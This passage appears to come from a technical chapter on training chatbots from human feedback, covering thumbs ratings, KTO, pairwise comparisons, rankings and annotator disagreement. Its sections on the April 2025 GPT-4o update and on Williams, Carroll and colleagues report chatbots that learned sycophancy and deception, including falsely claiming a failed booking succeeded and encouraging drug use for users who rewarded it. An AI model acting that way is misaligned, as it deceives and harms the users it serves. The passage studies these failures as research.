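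Some developers learn from how users behave after a chatbot's message. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) trained chatbots on signals such as whether the user replied, how long the conversation lasted and how cheerful the user's replies were. Annotators preferred several of these chatbots to the baseline. But the chatbot trained to get replies produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocation keeps people talking. Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3 instead let users who gave a thumbs down state the reason, according to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023).

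### Praise for improvement

A person's threshold can also depend on the learner. Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008) introduced a method in which a person watches a program act and rewards or punishes what it does. The program learns to predict this feedback and picks the action it expects to be rewarded most. With human trainers, it learned to clear more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned alone. TAMER assumes the trainer has a fixed rule, which *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes as assigning −1, 0 or +1 to each action in each situation.

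People don't seem to follow a fixed rule when they give approval. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) found that their feedback depends on how well the learner currently behaves. A trainer may praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and criticise it once the learner can do better. Suppose an action is worth 5 to her. She gives it a thumbs up when the learner averages 2 and a thumbs down when the learner averages 8. If the learner pools the two labels, it infers that she is undecided about the action, even though its value to her never changed.

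The paper's method, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour. The learner then settles on behaviour that no small change would improve. The researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot several tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended it to learning from raw images in the game Minecraft. Because this kind of feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, anyone who stores thumbs from an old chatbot to train a new one needs to record which version each user was judging.

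### How KTO trains a language model on thumbs

DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, but thumbs usually come one answer at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method for such data, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their *prospect theory* holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO works as follows:

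1. For each labelled answer, calculate $r = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, the log ratio that DPO also uses.
2. Estimate the reference point $z_0$, the average of this quantity over all the answers the chatbot might now give. Sampling those answers would be slow, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the results and replaces a negative average with 0.
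3. Give the answer a value of $\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))$ if it got a thumbs up, or $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))$ if it got a thumbs down.
4. Adjust the chatbot to raise the average value, holding $z_0$ fixed during the adjustment.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of labels. When there are ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting each thumbs up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs down. The reference point $z_0$ discourages crude changes, because if the chatbot makes an approved answer more likely by making everything similar more likely too, $z_0$ also rises and the value hardly improves.

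KTO assumes that people judge an answer against everything else the chatbot might say. As in COACH, this standard changes as the chatbot learns, but KTO uses the same standard for everyone. It does not estimate how strict each user is, so if a strict user and a lenient user value an answer equally but label it differently, their labels push the chatbot in opposite directions. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that KTO's underlying theory, which is based on gambles for money, almost certainly misdescribes how people value text.

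In the researchers' experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, the chatbot Zephyr scored 53.5% when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with DPO. Without the reference point, the KTO score fell to 49.5%. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after they discarded 90% of the approved answers.

However, the researchers created most of these labels from comparisons, marking the winner of each pair as desirable and the loser as undesirable, even if both were good or both were bad. The experiments show that KTO's formula works, but they do not test it on labels from people with different thresholds.

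Later studies found a smaller difference, and not always in KTO's favour. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of several sizes under matched conditions and tested them on the same kind of school mathematics. KTO led DPO 51.2% to 49.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, but trailed 80.2% to 83.9% at 7 billion. In a larger set of runs at the smaller size, no alternative to DPO, including KTO, beat it by a statistically significant margin. Li also built the training data from pairs.

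The best reference point seems to depend on the data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) compared KTO with a version that fixes $z_0$ at 0. One version was clearly better on each dataset, but it was not always the same one, and KTO sometimes took 60% longer to train. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that KTO has an extra setting to tune and that holding $z_0$ fixed could in principle stop training from converging. *Binary Classifier Optimization*, a 2025 alternative, trains the chatbot as a classifier that separates approved from rejected answers. According to *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026), the classifier's loss is provably never smaller than DPO's, so reducing it also limits DPO's loss without needing paired answers.

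Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already yes or no, especially if one label is much rarer than the other. For comparisons, they expect DPO to do better when the data are clean and KTO when people contradict one another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's flattering GPT‑4o update shows how approval can go wrong in a widely used product. OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In a fuller account published on 2 May, it said it believed that the new thumbs signal and the other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

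OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so if users reward agreeable answers, the trials can favour the same flattery as the training signal. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' response.

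By the Sunday after launch the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and later withdrew the update. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to try some models with volunteers first and to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback.

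Neither account describes a version trained without the thumbs data, so they do not show how much of the flattery that data caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also said the signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong.

### Training on user approval

Han and colleagues varied the weight on user approval. They trained a reward model on a million messages from Meta's chatbot to predict which would receive a heart. Then they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

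| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because users often gave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

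The reward model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, which the team had not trained on hearts, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. More data of the same kind would have improved its predictions of hearts, but hearts don't measure whether an answer is true.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues looked for worse behaviour in simulations where language models played the users and rated a chatbot's replies. They trained the chatbot with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations, let it talk to new users, and repeated the cycle. The chatbot started out safety-trained and behaved well in most of the tests.

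In one test, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs down, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another test, users described urges, such as to use drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them, so the chatbot learned to give such replies. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

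Remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. When another model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the results do not show how often real users would. But they show that a low average rate of harm can hide serious harm to a few people. The researchers expect other training methods to produce the same behaviour, because the feedback causes it.

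### When a thumb is enough

Many decisions require only a pass or a fail. A clinic may need to know whether it can send an answer to a patient, and a shop may need to know whether its chatbot solved a customer's problem. Approval labels are enough for such decisions if the person giving them can check the result and her threshold for approval is the one that matters. Comparing two answers would not be enough, because the better one may still be unfit to send.

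Thumbs are also easy to collect. Each label carries at most one bit of information, but users supply it for free and can click in a moment. That is part of the appeal for services such as Netflix, which replaced its star ratings with thumbs in 2017. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO expecting that a large number of labels could make up for a weaker signal.

Clear instructions can correct a wrong threshold for approval, but collecting more labels does not. "Was this helpful?" leaves each person to choose her own standard, whereas "Could a nurse give this to a patient without changing it?" gives everyone nearly the same one. A developer can also avoid the problems of who chooses to click and what a missing click means by having nurses check the doses in a random sample of answers and then answer the second question about each.

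## Choosing between answers: comparisons and rankings

Comparisons avoid the problem of the unknown threshold. The strict cook and the lenient cook may disagree about whether a recipe deserves a thumbs up, but if both like it better than a second recipe, both will choose it. But a comparison doesn't let either cook report how much better it is. The learner has to infer that from how often people choose each answer, and its estimate depends on the formula it uses.

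### Turning choice shares into distances

The Bradley–Terry model turns a choice share of 73% into a utility gap of about 1.0, the logarithm of 0.73/0.27, and a share of 99% into a gap of about 4.6. These figures assume that the noise in annotators' choices follows a logistic distribution. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe each answer as having a fixed utility, to which each annotator adds a personal bias before picking the answer with the higher total. This gives the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. A normal distribution gives the model that L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927 instead, and the same shares then correspond to different gaps.

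| Share choosing the better answer | Gap, logistic curve | Gap, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.33 |
| Ratio of the two gaps | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The change in the ratio can reverse a decision, although the bell curve's smaller numbers don't matter in themselves, because utility has no natural unit. Suppose an update to a chatbot improves its answers to four of five equally common prompts and worsens its answer to the fifth. People prefer the new answer 73% of the time on each of the four, and the old answer 99% of the time on the fifth. With the logistic curve, the update gains 4.0 units of utility and loses 4.6, so the developer should reject it. With the bell curve, it gains about 2.5 and loses about 2.3, so the developer should accept it. More labels on these five pairs would not help the developer choose between the curves, since both fit the shares exactly.

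Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove a general version of this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* A learner that doesn't know the curve may be unable to determine the best course of action, even if it has narrowed the possibilities to two curves. Sun and colleagues say the logistic curve is popular because it is mathematically convenient and fits data better, and they cite work on rating game players.

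A curve that is right for one pair of answers may be wrong for another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs. The answers in the first are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. If people choose the better answer 99% of the time in both pairs, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both a gap of 4.6. Here the share of people who choose the better answer measures how easy the difference is to see. Raters with no medical training might miss the dangerous advice more often than the typo, and the learner would then treat the typo as the more serious fault.

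Most datasets don't contain choice shares. Whitfill and Slocum point out that they usually hold a single label for each pair, so the observed share is either 0% or 100%. Chatbot Arena is an exception because it compares whole chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. Each answer in a typical reward model's data appears in only one comparison.

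A reward model makes up for this by generalising from similar answers. If the answer without a typo wins 99% of the time across thousands of different prompts, the model can learn a gap of 4.6 for typos without seeing any pair twice. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network can learn accurate choice probabilities this way, given enough data and a utility function that varies smoothly with the network's input features. Their theorem assumes the logistic curve, so it doesn't help with the typo and the medical error.

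### The impossibility theorem

Without noise, each comparison shows only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only such comparisons, however many, can pick the most preferred language model for every possible set of available models and every possible preference.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the prompts are a question about a drug dose and a request for a birthday poem.

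1. Model 1 gives the better answer about the dose, and model 2 writes the better poem. They answer every other prompt identically.
2. A hospital and a greeting-card company agree on which answer to each prompt is better. The hospital cares more about the dose, so it prefers model 1. The card company cares more about the poem, so it prefers model 2.
3. Because they agree on every pair of answers, they supply identical data.
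4. An algorithm that receives identical data returns the same model to both. Whichever model it returns, one of them would have preferred the other.

Counting how many prompts each model wins can favor the less valuable model. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100, while its rival makes stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each on two others. The rival wins two of the three prompts, but its improvements are worth only 0.4 in total.

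The theorem doesn't depend on disagreement between annotators. Whitfill and Slocum treat all the preferences as those of a single developer. The hospital and the card company are two developers that the learner cannot tell apart.

They also work out what the learner would need to know. Two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ represent the same preferences over models exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x)$$

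for some positive number $a$ that is the same for every prompt and some constant $b(x)$ that may differ between prompts. The learner therefore doesn't need to know whether a correct dose is worth more than a good poem. It needs to know how much is lost when each answer gets worse, measured on one scale for all prompts. Whitfill and Slocum derive this by treating a model as a kind of gamble, in which chance decides which prompt arrives. The traveller's ranking was not enough to choose between trains for the same reason.

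The theorem applies only where the developer faces a trade-off. If one available model gave the best answer to every prompt, comparisons would be enough to find it. Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs are normal, because developers keep a model close to its starting point and a network of a given size can represent only some combinations of answers. But the theorem doesn't show how much utility a wrong choice would lose.

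### Prompts as voters

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how much can be lost. They assume that a language model leaves its first stage of training with a fixed set of strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step, and that later training changes only which strategy the model uses for which queries. This simplifies a process that researchers still debate, but Zhao and colleagues cite several studies in which later training mostly reinforced existing abilities.

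The model can't tell every query apart, so it has to use one strategy for many of them. Zhao and colleagues compare choosing that strategy to an election. The queries are the voters, the strategies are the candidates, and each voter ranks the candidates by the utility of the answers they would produce.

One way to count such votes is the *Borda count*. With $m$ candidates, each voter gives $m-1$ points to their first choice, $m-2$ to their second, and so on down to 0 for their last. The candidate with the most points wins. A candidate's total equals the number of one-to-one comparisons it wins across all voters. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule.

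In their example, a model must use one strategy for three queries. Strategy A is best for the first two and useless for the third. Strategy C is worth $1-\alpha$ on the first two and $\beta$ on the third. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the utilities are as follows.

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
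| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

C has the highest total, but the Borda count picks A. A Bradley–Terry model makes the same mistake when it is fitted to every comparison in the table without data on which query each came from. Its best-fitting scores are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. Zhao and colleagues call C a *compromise candidate* because it is never the best strategy for a query but does reasonably well on all of them.

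A different voting rule would not solve the problem. If $\alpha$ were 0.9, C would be worth only 0.1 on each of the first two queries. Its total would fall to 0.7, and A would be the right choice. The rankings would stay the same, so any rule that correctly picks C in the original case would still pick C here, where it is the wrong choice.

#### How large the loss can be

*Distortion* is the ratio between the best achievable total utility and the utility reached by a method that sees only comparisons. In the example it is 2.3/2, or 1.15. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any starting model and any learning algorithm, there are utilities for which

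$$\text{distortion} \ge c\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of strategies and $c$ is a constant. The bound holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and free of mistakes, and people can compare new answers as training proceeds.

A simplified case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a model has 100 strategies and can't tell any queries apart.

1. Divide the queries into ten equal groups. Queries in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, queries in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. All of them rank the remaining strategies in the same fixed order.
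2. The algorithm sees these rankings and settles on a mix of strategies. At least one of the first ten, say strategy 7, gets no more than 10% of the mix.
3. Now choose the least favourable utilities that fit the rankings. In group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. In the other groups, every strategy is worth about 0.01.
4. The trained model earns at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019 on average. Using strategy 7 every time would earn 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is nearly six times as much.

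With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 51. Real models can distinguish some queries, but the full proof shows that when queries far outnumber strategies and internal distinctions, the queries can still be divided into groups that the model can hardly separate.

Noisy choices don't always rescue the learner. Zhao and colleagues consider another version of the Bradley–Terry model:

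$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u_1}{u_1 + u_2}$$

Suppose people choose each answer with probability proportional to its utility. If two answers have utilities of 0.9 and 0.1, people choose the better one 90% of the time. If the utilities are 0.009 and 0.001, they still choose it 90% of the time, although the difference is a hundred times smaller. The learner can infer only the ratio of the utilities from these choices, so it can't tell which queries matter most. Under this model, distortion can grow in proportion to $m$.

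This bound is higher than the one for noiseless data, but that doesn't mean noise does harm, because the two bounds make different assumptions about utilities. The square-root bound holds even when the utilities of all the strategies add up to 1 for each query, while the linear bound allows some queries to matter far more than others.

According to Sun and colleagues, Bradley and Terry's original model had this ratio form. Setting $r = \log u$ turns it into the usual formula, so both versions fit any set of choices equally well. They differ in whether the developer should average $r$ or $u$ across prompts, and choices between answers to the same prompt can't show which is right.

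Both bounds describe the worst case, since the utilities in the proofs are chosen after the algorithm's behavior is known, so a developer can't use them to estimate the loss in an ordinary training run. The practical question is whether useful strategies resemble C, and Zhao and colleagues looked for one that does.

### The backtracking experiment

*Backtracking* is a reasoning model's habit of stopping to recheck or revise a step. Zhao and colleagues examined backtracking in DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on ten problems and found that it corrected no error in the vast majority of cases. They argue that it is still useful, because a model can't reliably tell in advance which steps need checking. Backtracking would then be a compromise candidate, since it makes most answers slightly worse but occasionally corrects one.

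To test whether comparisons would discourage backtracking, the researchers took questions from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks and sampled ten answers to each from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They kept only the correct answers and formed pairs in which one answer backtracked and the other did not. A second model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, acted as the annotator. It received either instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT or a short request to pick the better answer.

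| Pair | Instructions | Chose the direct answer, LiveBench | Chose the direct answer, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking answer, shortest direct answer | InstructGPT-style | 52% | 78% |
| Same | Short | 70% | 94% |
| Shortest backtracking answer, shortest direct answer | InstructGPT-style | 56% | 72% |
| Same | Short | 70% | 78% |

The judge chose the direct answer more often in every condition, even when the researchers reduced the difference in length. Its preference was weak on the LiveBench pairs in the first row, where it chose the backtracking answer 41% of the time. A Gemini model trained for reasoning also favoured direct answers when used as the judge.

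The experiment used no human annotators, so it shows only how one family of models judges such pairs. People might tolerate visible checking more or less than these models do. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a model on these preferences to see whether it would backtrack less.

The experiment is also limited because it keeps only correct answers. Suppose a direct strategy solves 80 problems out of 100, and a careful strategy solves the same 80 and 15 more. A correct direct answer has a utility of 1, and a correct careful answer has a utility of 0.95 because it takes longer to read. The careful strategy loses 80 comparisons and wins 15, even though its total utility is higher (about 90, compared with 80). If the direct strategy solved only 40 of those 95 problems, the careful strategy would win 55 comparisons and lose 40. The experiment doesn't show which case is more typical because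 it includes only problems that both strategies solved.

If developers know that backtracking is useful, they can tell annotators not to penalise it. Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better, which would work for tasks where answers mostly either succeed or fail. Neither instruction helps developers discover a useful strategy that nobody has identified. For that, Zhao and colleagues recommend adding a small number of cardinal labels.

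### When the noise curve is known or can be learned

Comparisons can be enough if the learner knows how noise relates to utility. Wang and colleagues prove this for a method that converts comparisons into rewards:

1. The learner picks one course of action as a fixed reference.
2. When it needs the reward for a new course, it asks people to compare that course with the reference many times.
3. It uses the known curve to turn the share of wins into a difference in utility, and passes the result to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
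4. It keeps a list of the reward functions that still fit the answers. If they all nearly agree about a new course, it doesn't ask.

Under suitable conditions, this method finds a nearly optimal way of acting with no more practice in the environment than an algorithm that receives the true rewards needs. The curve must also have a minimum slope over the whole range of utilities, so that a larger gap always produces a noticeably larger share.

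The logistic curve meets this condition but becomes very flat when the gap between two answers is large. If people are evenly split, about 400 comparisons are enough to measure the gap with a standard error of 0.1. If 99% choose the same answer, the same precision takes about 10,000 comparisons. At a gap of 10, people choose the worse answer only once in about 22,000 comparisons, and the learner needs around 2.2 million. The differences that matter most for safety may therefore require the most comparisons to measure.

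Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that the learner may not need to know the curve in advance. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The utility gap between A and C must be the sum of those two gaps, so people should choose A over C 88.0% of the time with the logistic curve and 89.0% with the bell curve. How often they actually choose A over C is therefore evidence about the curve. If people compare at least three answers to the same prompt, and the gaps between answers vary enough, such checks identify the utilities up to the scale $a$ and the constants $b(x)$ that Whitfill and Slocum's result allows.

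In this example, telling 88% from 89% would take thousands of comparisons of the same pairs. Kallus's methods instead pool many prompts and fit the curve together with the chatbot, which they can do because he assumes that one curve applies to every prompt. The typo and the medical error are a problem for that assumption. If people notice typos reliably for reasons unrelated to how much typos matter, the learner still gives both faults the same weight.

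### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Comparisons can reveal more if people judge how good a decision was instead of how well things turned out. Most methods that learn from fragments of behaviour assume that people add up the rewards in each fragment and prefer the one with the larger total. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far the actions fall short of the best available ones.

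Their example compares two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because it includes no penalty for the crash, while the second includes one for the scrape. The second clip has less regret, and the researchers expect most people to prefer it.

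Comparing trips by regret would also solve the problem of the wedding trip. If the dinner is worth 0.9, the slow direct train is the better decision, but a traveller who compares outcomes still ranks the ceremony above the dinner. If she compares decisions, she prefers the trip on the direct train to any trip on the fast route, even one that got her to the ceremony. If the dinner is worth 0.1, she prefers any trip on the fast route, even one that left her stranded at the junction. One comparison is therefore enough to choose between the routes. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best ways of acting, with or without noise.

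They also show that when people compare fragments by total reward, their choices may not reveal the reward's zero point. Suppose a game subtracts 1 point per step until the agent reaches a goal. If people compare only fragments of equal length, adding 1 point per step instead would produce the same choices, because the switch raises both totals equally. An agent trained on the positive reward would avoid the goal to keep collecting points. Knox and colleagues suggest that this ambiguity may partly explain why researchers often make every task run for a fixed number of steps.

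To see which theory describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, where players had to reach a destination while avoiding obstacles and sheep. After removing people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured how badly each theory predicted the choices, on a scale where guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better. Regret scored 0.57 and the sum of rewards 0.62. With small training sets of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, agents trained under the regret model reached near-optimal play more often, but with large training sets, both models led to near-optimal play.

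This result modestly supports the regret theory, but it doesn't address the wedding problem, because the delivery game involved no chance and so doesn't show whether people ignore luck when they compare decisions. The theory also requires people to recognise the best decision, which is in effect the problem the developer wanted the system to solve. A traveller who overestimates how reliable the connection is will pass her mistake on to the learner.

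Regret makes no difference for ordinary chatbot feedback. Knox and colleagues note that the two theories make the same predictions when both courses of action start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete answers to one prompt meet these conditions. Regret matters more for robots, and for software agents whose actions can succeed or fail by luck.

### Methods and tasks that need only order

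Some methods use only the ranking of answers, since that is what comparisons reveal. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) does this for training with a reward model. It modifies *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and scores them. GRPO subtracts the average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. Answers with positive results become more likely and answers with negative results less likely. GOPO replaces these results with evenly spaced numbers, from 2 for the best answer down to −2 for the worst.

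For example, the two nurses agreed on the order of the three answers about painkillers, but the second nurse considered the bare "yes" almost as bad as the advice to double the dose.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nurse's utilities | 10 | 9 | −50 |
| GRPO signal from them | 0.72 | 0.69 | −1.41 |
| Second nurse's utilities | 10 | −49 | −50 |
| GRPO signal from them | 1.41 | −0.69 | −0.72 |
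| GOPO signal, both nurses | 2 | 0 | −2 |

GOPO treats the nurses alike. This loses information if the scores measure utility accurately, but Choi and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on comparisons usually identifies the better answer but doesn't reliably measure how much better it is. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on summarising, chat and following instructions, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge the summaries and chat answers. For the largest model, GPT-5 picked GOPO's summaries over GRPO's 52% to 61% of the time and its chat answers 46% to 59% of the time, depending on the stage of training and the sampling settings. On these two tasks, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

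Some of that speed may come from larger updates. By the paper's formula, with eight answers per prompt, the random part of GOPO's updates has an average squared size about 1.7 times that of GRPO's. The judge gave every prompt equal weight, so the win rates don't show which method did better on the prompts that matter most.

GRPO already discards the relative importance of prompts. If it samples two answers per prompt, the better one gets 1 and the worse gets −1, whether the worse answer contains a typo or recommends a fatal dose. Using ranks also removes the remaining information about how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt. Neither method can make the trade-off in the impossibility theorem the way the hospital or the card company would want.

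*Sign-SZPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning more generally. It uses comparisons to estimate only whether one way of acting has a higher value than another, not by how much, so it doesn't require a known noise curve.

A system that only has to choose among finished answers to one prompt needs only their order from best to worst. For example, a developer may sample 16 answers, score them with a reward model and send the user the highest-scoring one. Sun and colleagues point out that any scores in the right order lead to the same choice, so the Bradley–Terry model is unnecessary for this task. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won or lost its comparison, and using its output as the score. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs and present the classifier as a more flexible alternative.

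Choosing between answers covers many everyday uses, such as picking the clearest of several summaries. It doesn't cover choosing between two chatbots that are each better on different prompts, or between a consistent chatbot and one that occasionally gives dangerous advice.

### What a full ranking adds

If a person is perfectly consistent, her ranking of nine answers contains the same information as her choices in all 36 pairs, so ranking mainly saves work. Those 36 choices carry less information than 36 independent labels because many follow from the others. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C. There are 362,880 possible rankings of nine answers, so one ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, compared with 36 bits for 36 unrelated yes-or-no answers.

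The position of an answer in a ranking doesn't measure its utility. The first nurse ranks A, B and C one place apart, although B's utility is only 1 below A's and C's is 59 below B's. If a developer adds five answers with utilities between 9 and 10, A and B end up six places apart while B and C stay one place apart. The Borda count and GOPO treat equal steps in rank as equal differences in utility, which is accurate only if the answers' utilities are evenly spaced.

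If a person's rankings vary from one occasion to the next, the learner can use a model of that variation. The usual one is the *Plackett–Luce model*, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. It assumes that she picks the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three answers,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

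Under this model, pairs with no answer in common count as independent comparisons. A ranking of nine answers contains four such pairs. Wang and colleagues show that a learner could therefore make fewer requests, in proportion to the length of the list. The learner could even put several copies of A and B in one list and treat the ranking as separate comparisons.

But they doubt that this gain is real. A person who sees four copies of A and four of B in one list is unlikely to judge each pair separately. She would decide once which is better and rank all its copies above the others. The learner then couldn't tell from her single ranking how much better she thinks it is, and would have to ask her again on other occasions to find out how often she changes her mind.

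Separate comparisons can also reveal circular preferences, which a ranking hides. Wang and colleagues cite 1969 experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky, which found that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who has to rank all three must contradict at least one of these preferences, and the learning system can't tell from the ranking that they were circular.

No utility function can represent circular preferences, so Wang and colleagues consider a different goal, the *von Neumann winner*, which is a way of acting, possibly a random mixture, that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any alternative. When three answers form a perfect circle, it gives each one a third of the time. The von Neumann winner does best in comparisons, but it may not have the highest utility. In Zhao and colleagues' example, strategy A beats each rival on two queries out of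 three, so A is the von Neumann winner even though C has higher utility.

A ranking that includes answers to different prompts can sometimes show which of two differences in value is larger. Suppose the hospital ranks all four answers in the impossibility proof together, in the order correct dose, good poem, bad poem, wrong dose. Both poems lie between the two doses, so the difference between the doses must be larger, provided that the hospital judges all four answers on one scale. The card company might put the good poem first, the two doses next and the bad poem last, which implies that the difference between the poems is larger, so the learner can now tell the hospital and the card company apart. If the order is instead correct dose, good poem, wrong dose, bad poem, either difference could be the larger. Developers rarely collect such comparisons, although Sun and colleagues find no inherent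 advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt.

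## Telling real disagreement from noise

Comparisons are harder to interpret when they come from many people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, describe two chatbot answers to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One takes 356 words to go through the factors to consider. The other takes 53 words and explains that it depends on the person's taste. Suppose 1,000 annotators each make a forced choice, and 500 pick each answer. At least three explanations fit this result:

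- Everyone is unsure, and anyone might choose differently if asked again.
- Half the annotators always prefer long answers, and half always prefer short ones.
- Nobody has a preference, and the annotators picked one only because they had to.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If everyone is unsure, the developer can average out the noise and treat the answers as about equally good. If there are two camps, an average suits neither, so the chatbot should adapt to the user. If nobody has a preference, the developer should ask a different question or leave the pair out of the training data.

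### What a forced choice leaves open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that forced choices cannot separate these explanations when the developer doesn't know who made which choice. In their model, an annotator's true response to the pair is +1 for the long answer, −1 for the short one, or 0 for anything else, such as a tie, a refusal or "cannot say". A forced choice turns each 0 into +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. Let $m$ be one annotator's average response if she could answer afresh many times. The model then has three quantities:

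- *Aggregate preference*, $\mu$, is the average of $m$ across annotators.
- *Persistent disagreement*, $\tau$, is the variance of $m$ across annotators. It is 0 if they all have the same $m$, and 1 if two equal camps never waver.
- *Non-binary mass*, $\alpha$, is the share of true responses that are 0. It measures the missing preferences.

The share of annotators who choose the long answer is $(1+\mu)/2$, so forced choices reveal $\mu$. They reveal nothing else, because every combination that satisfies

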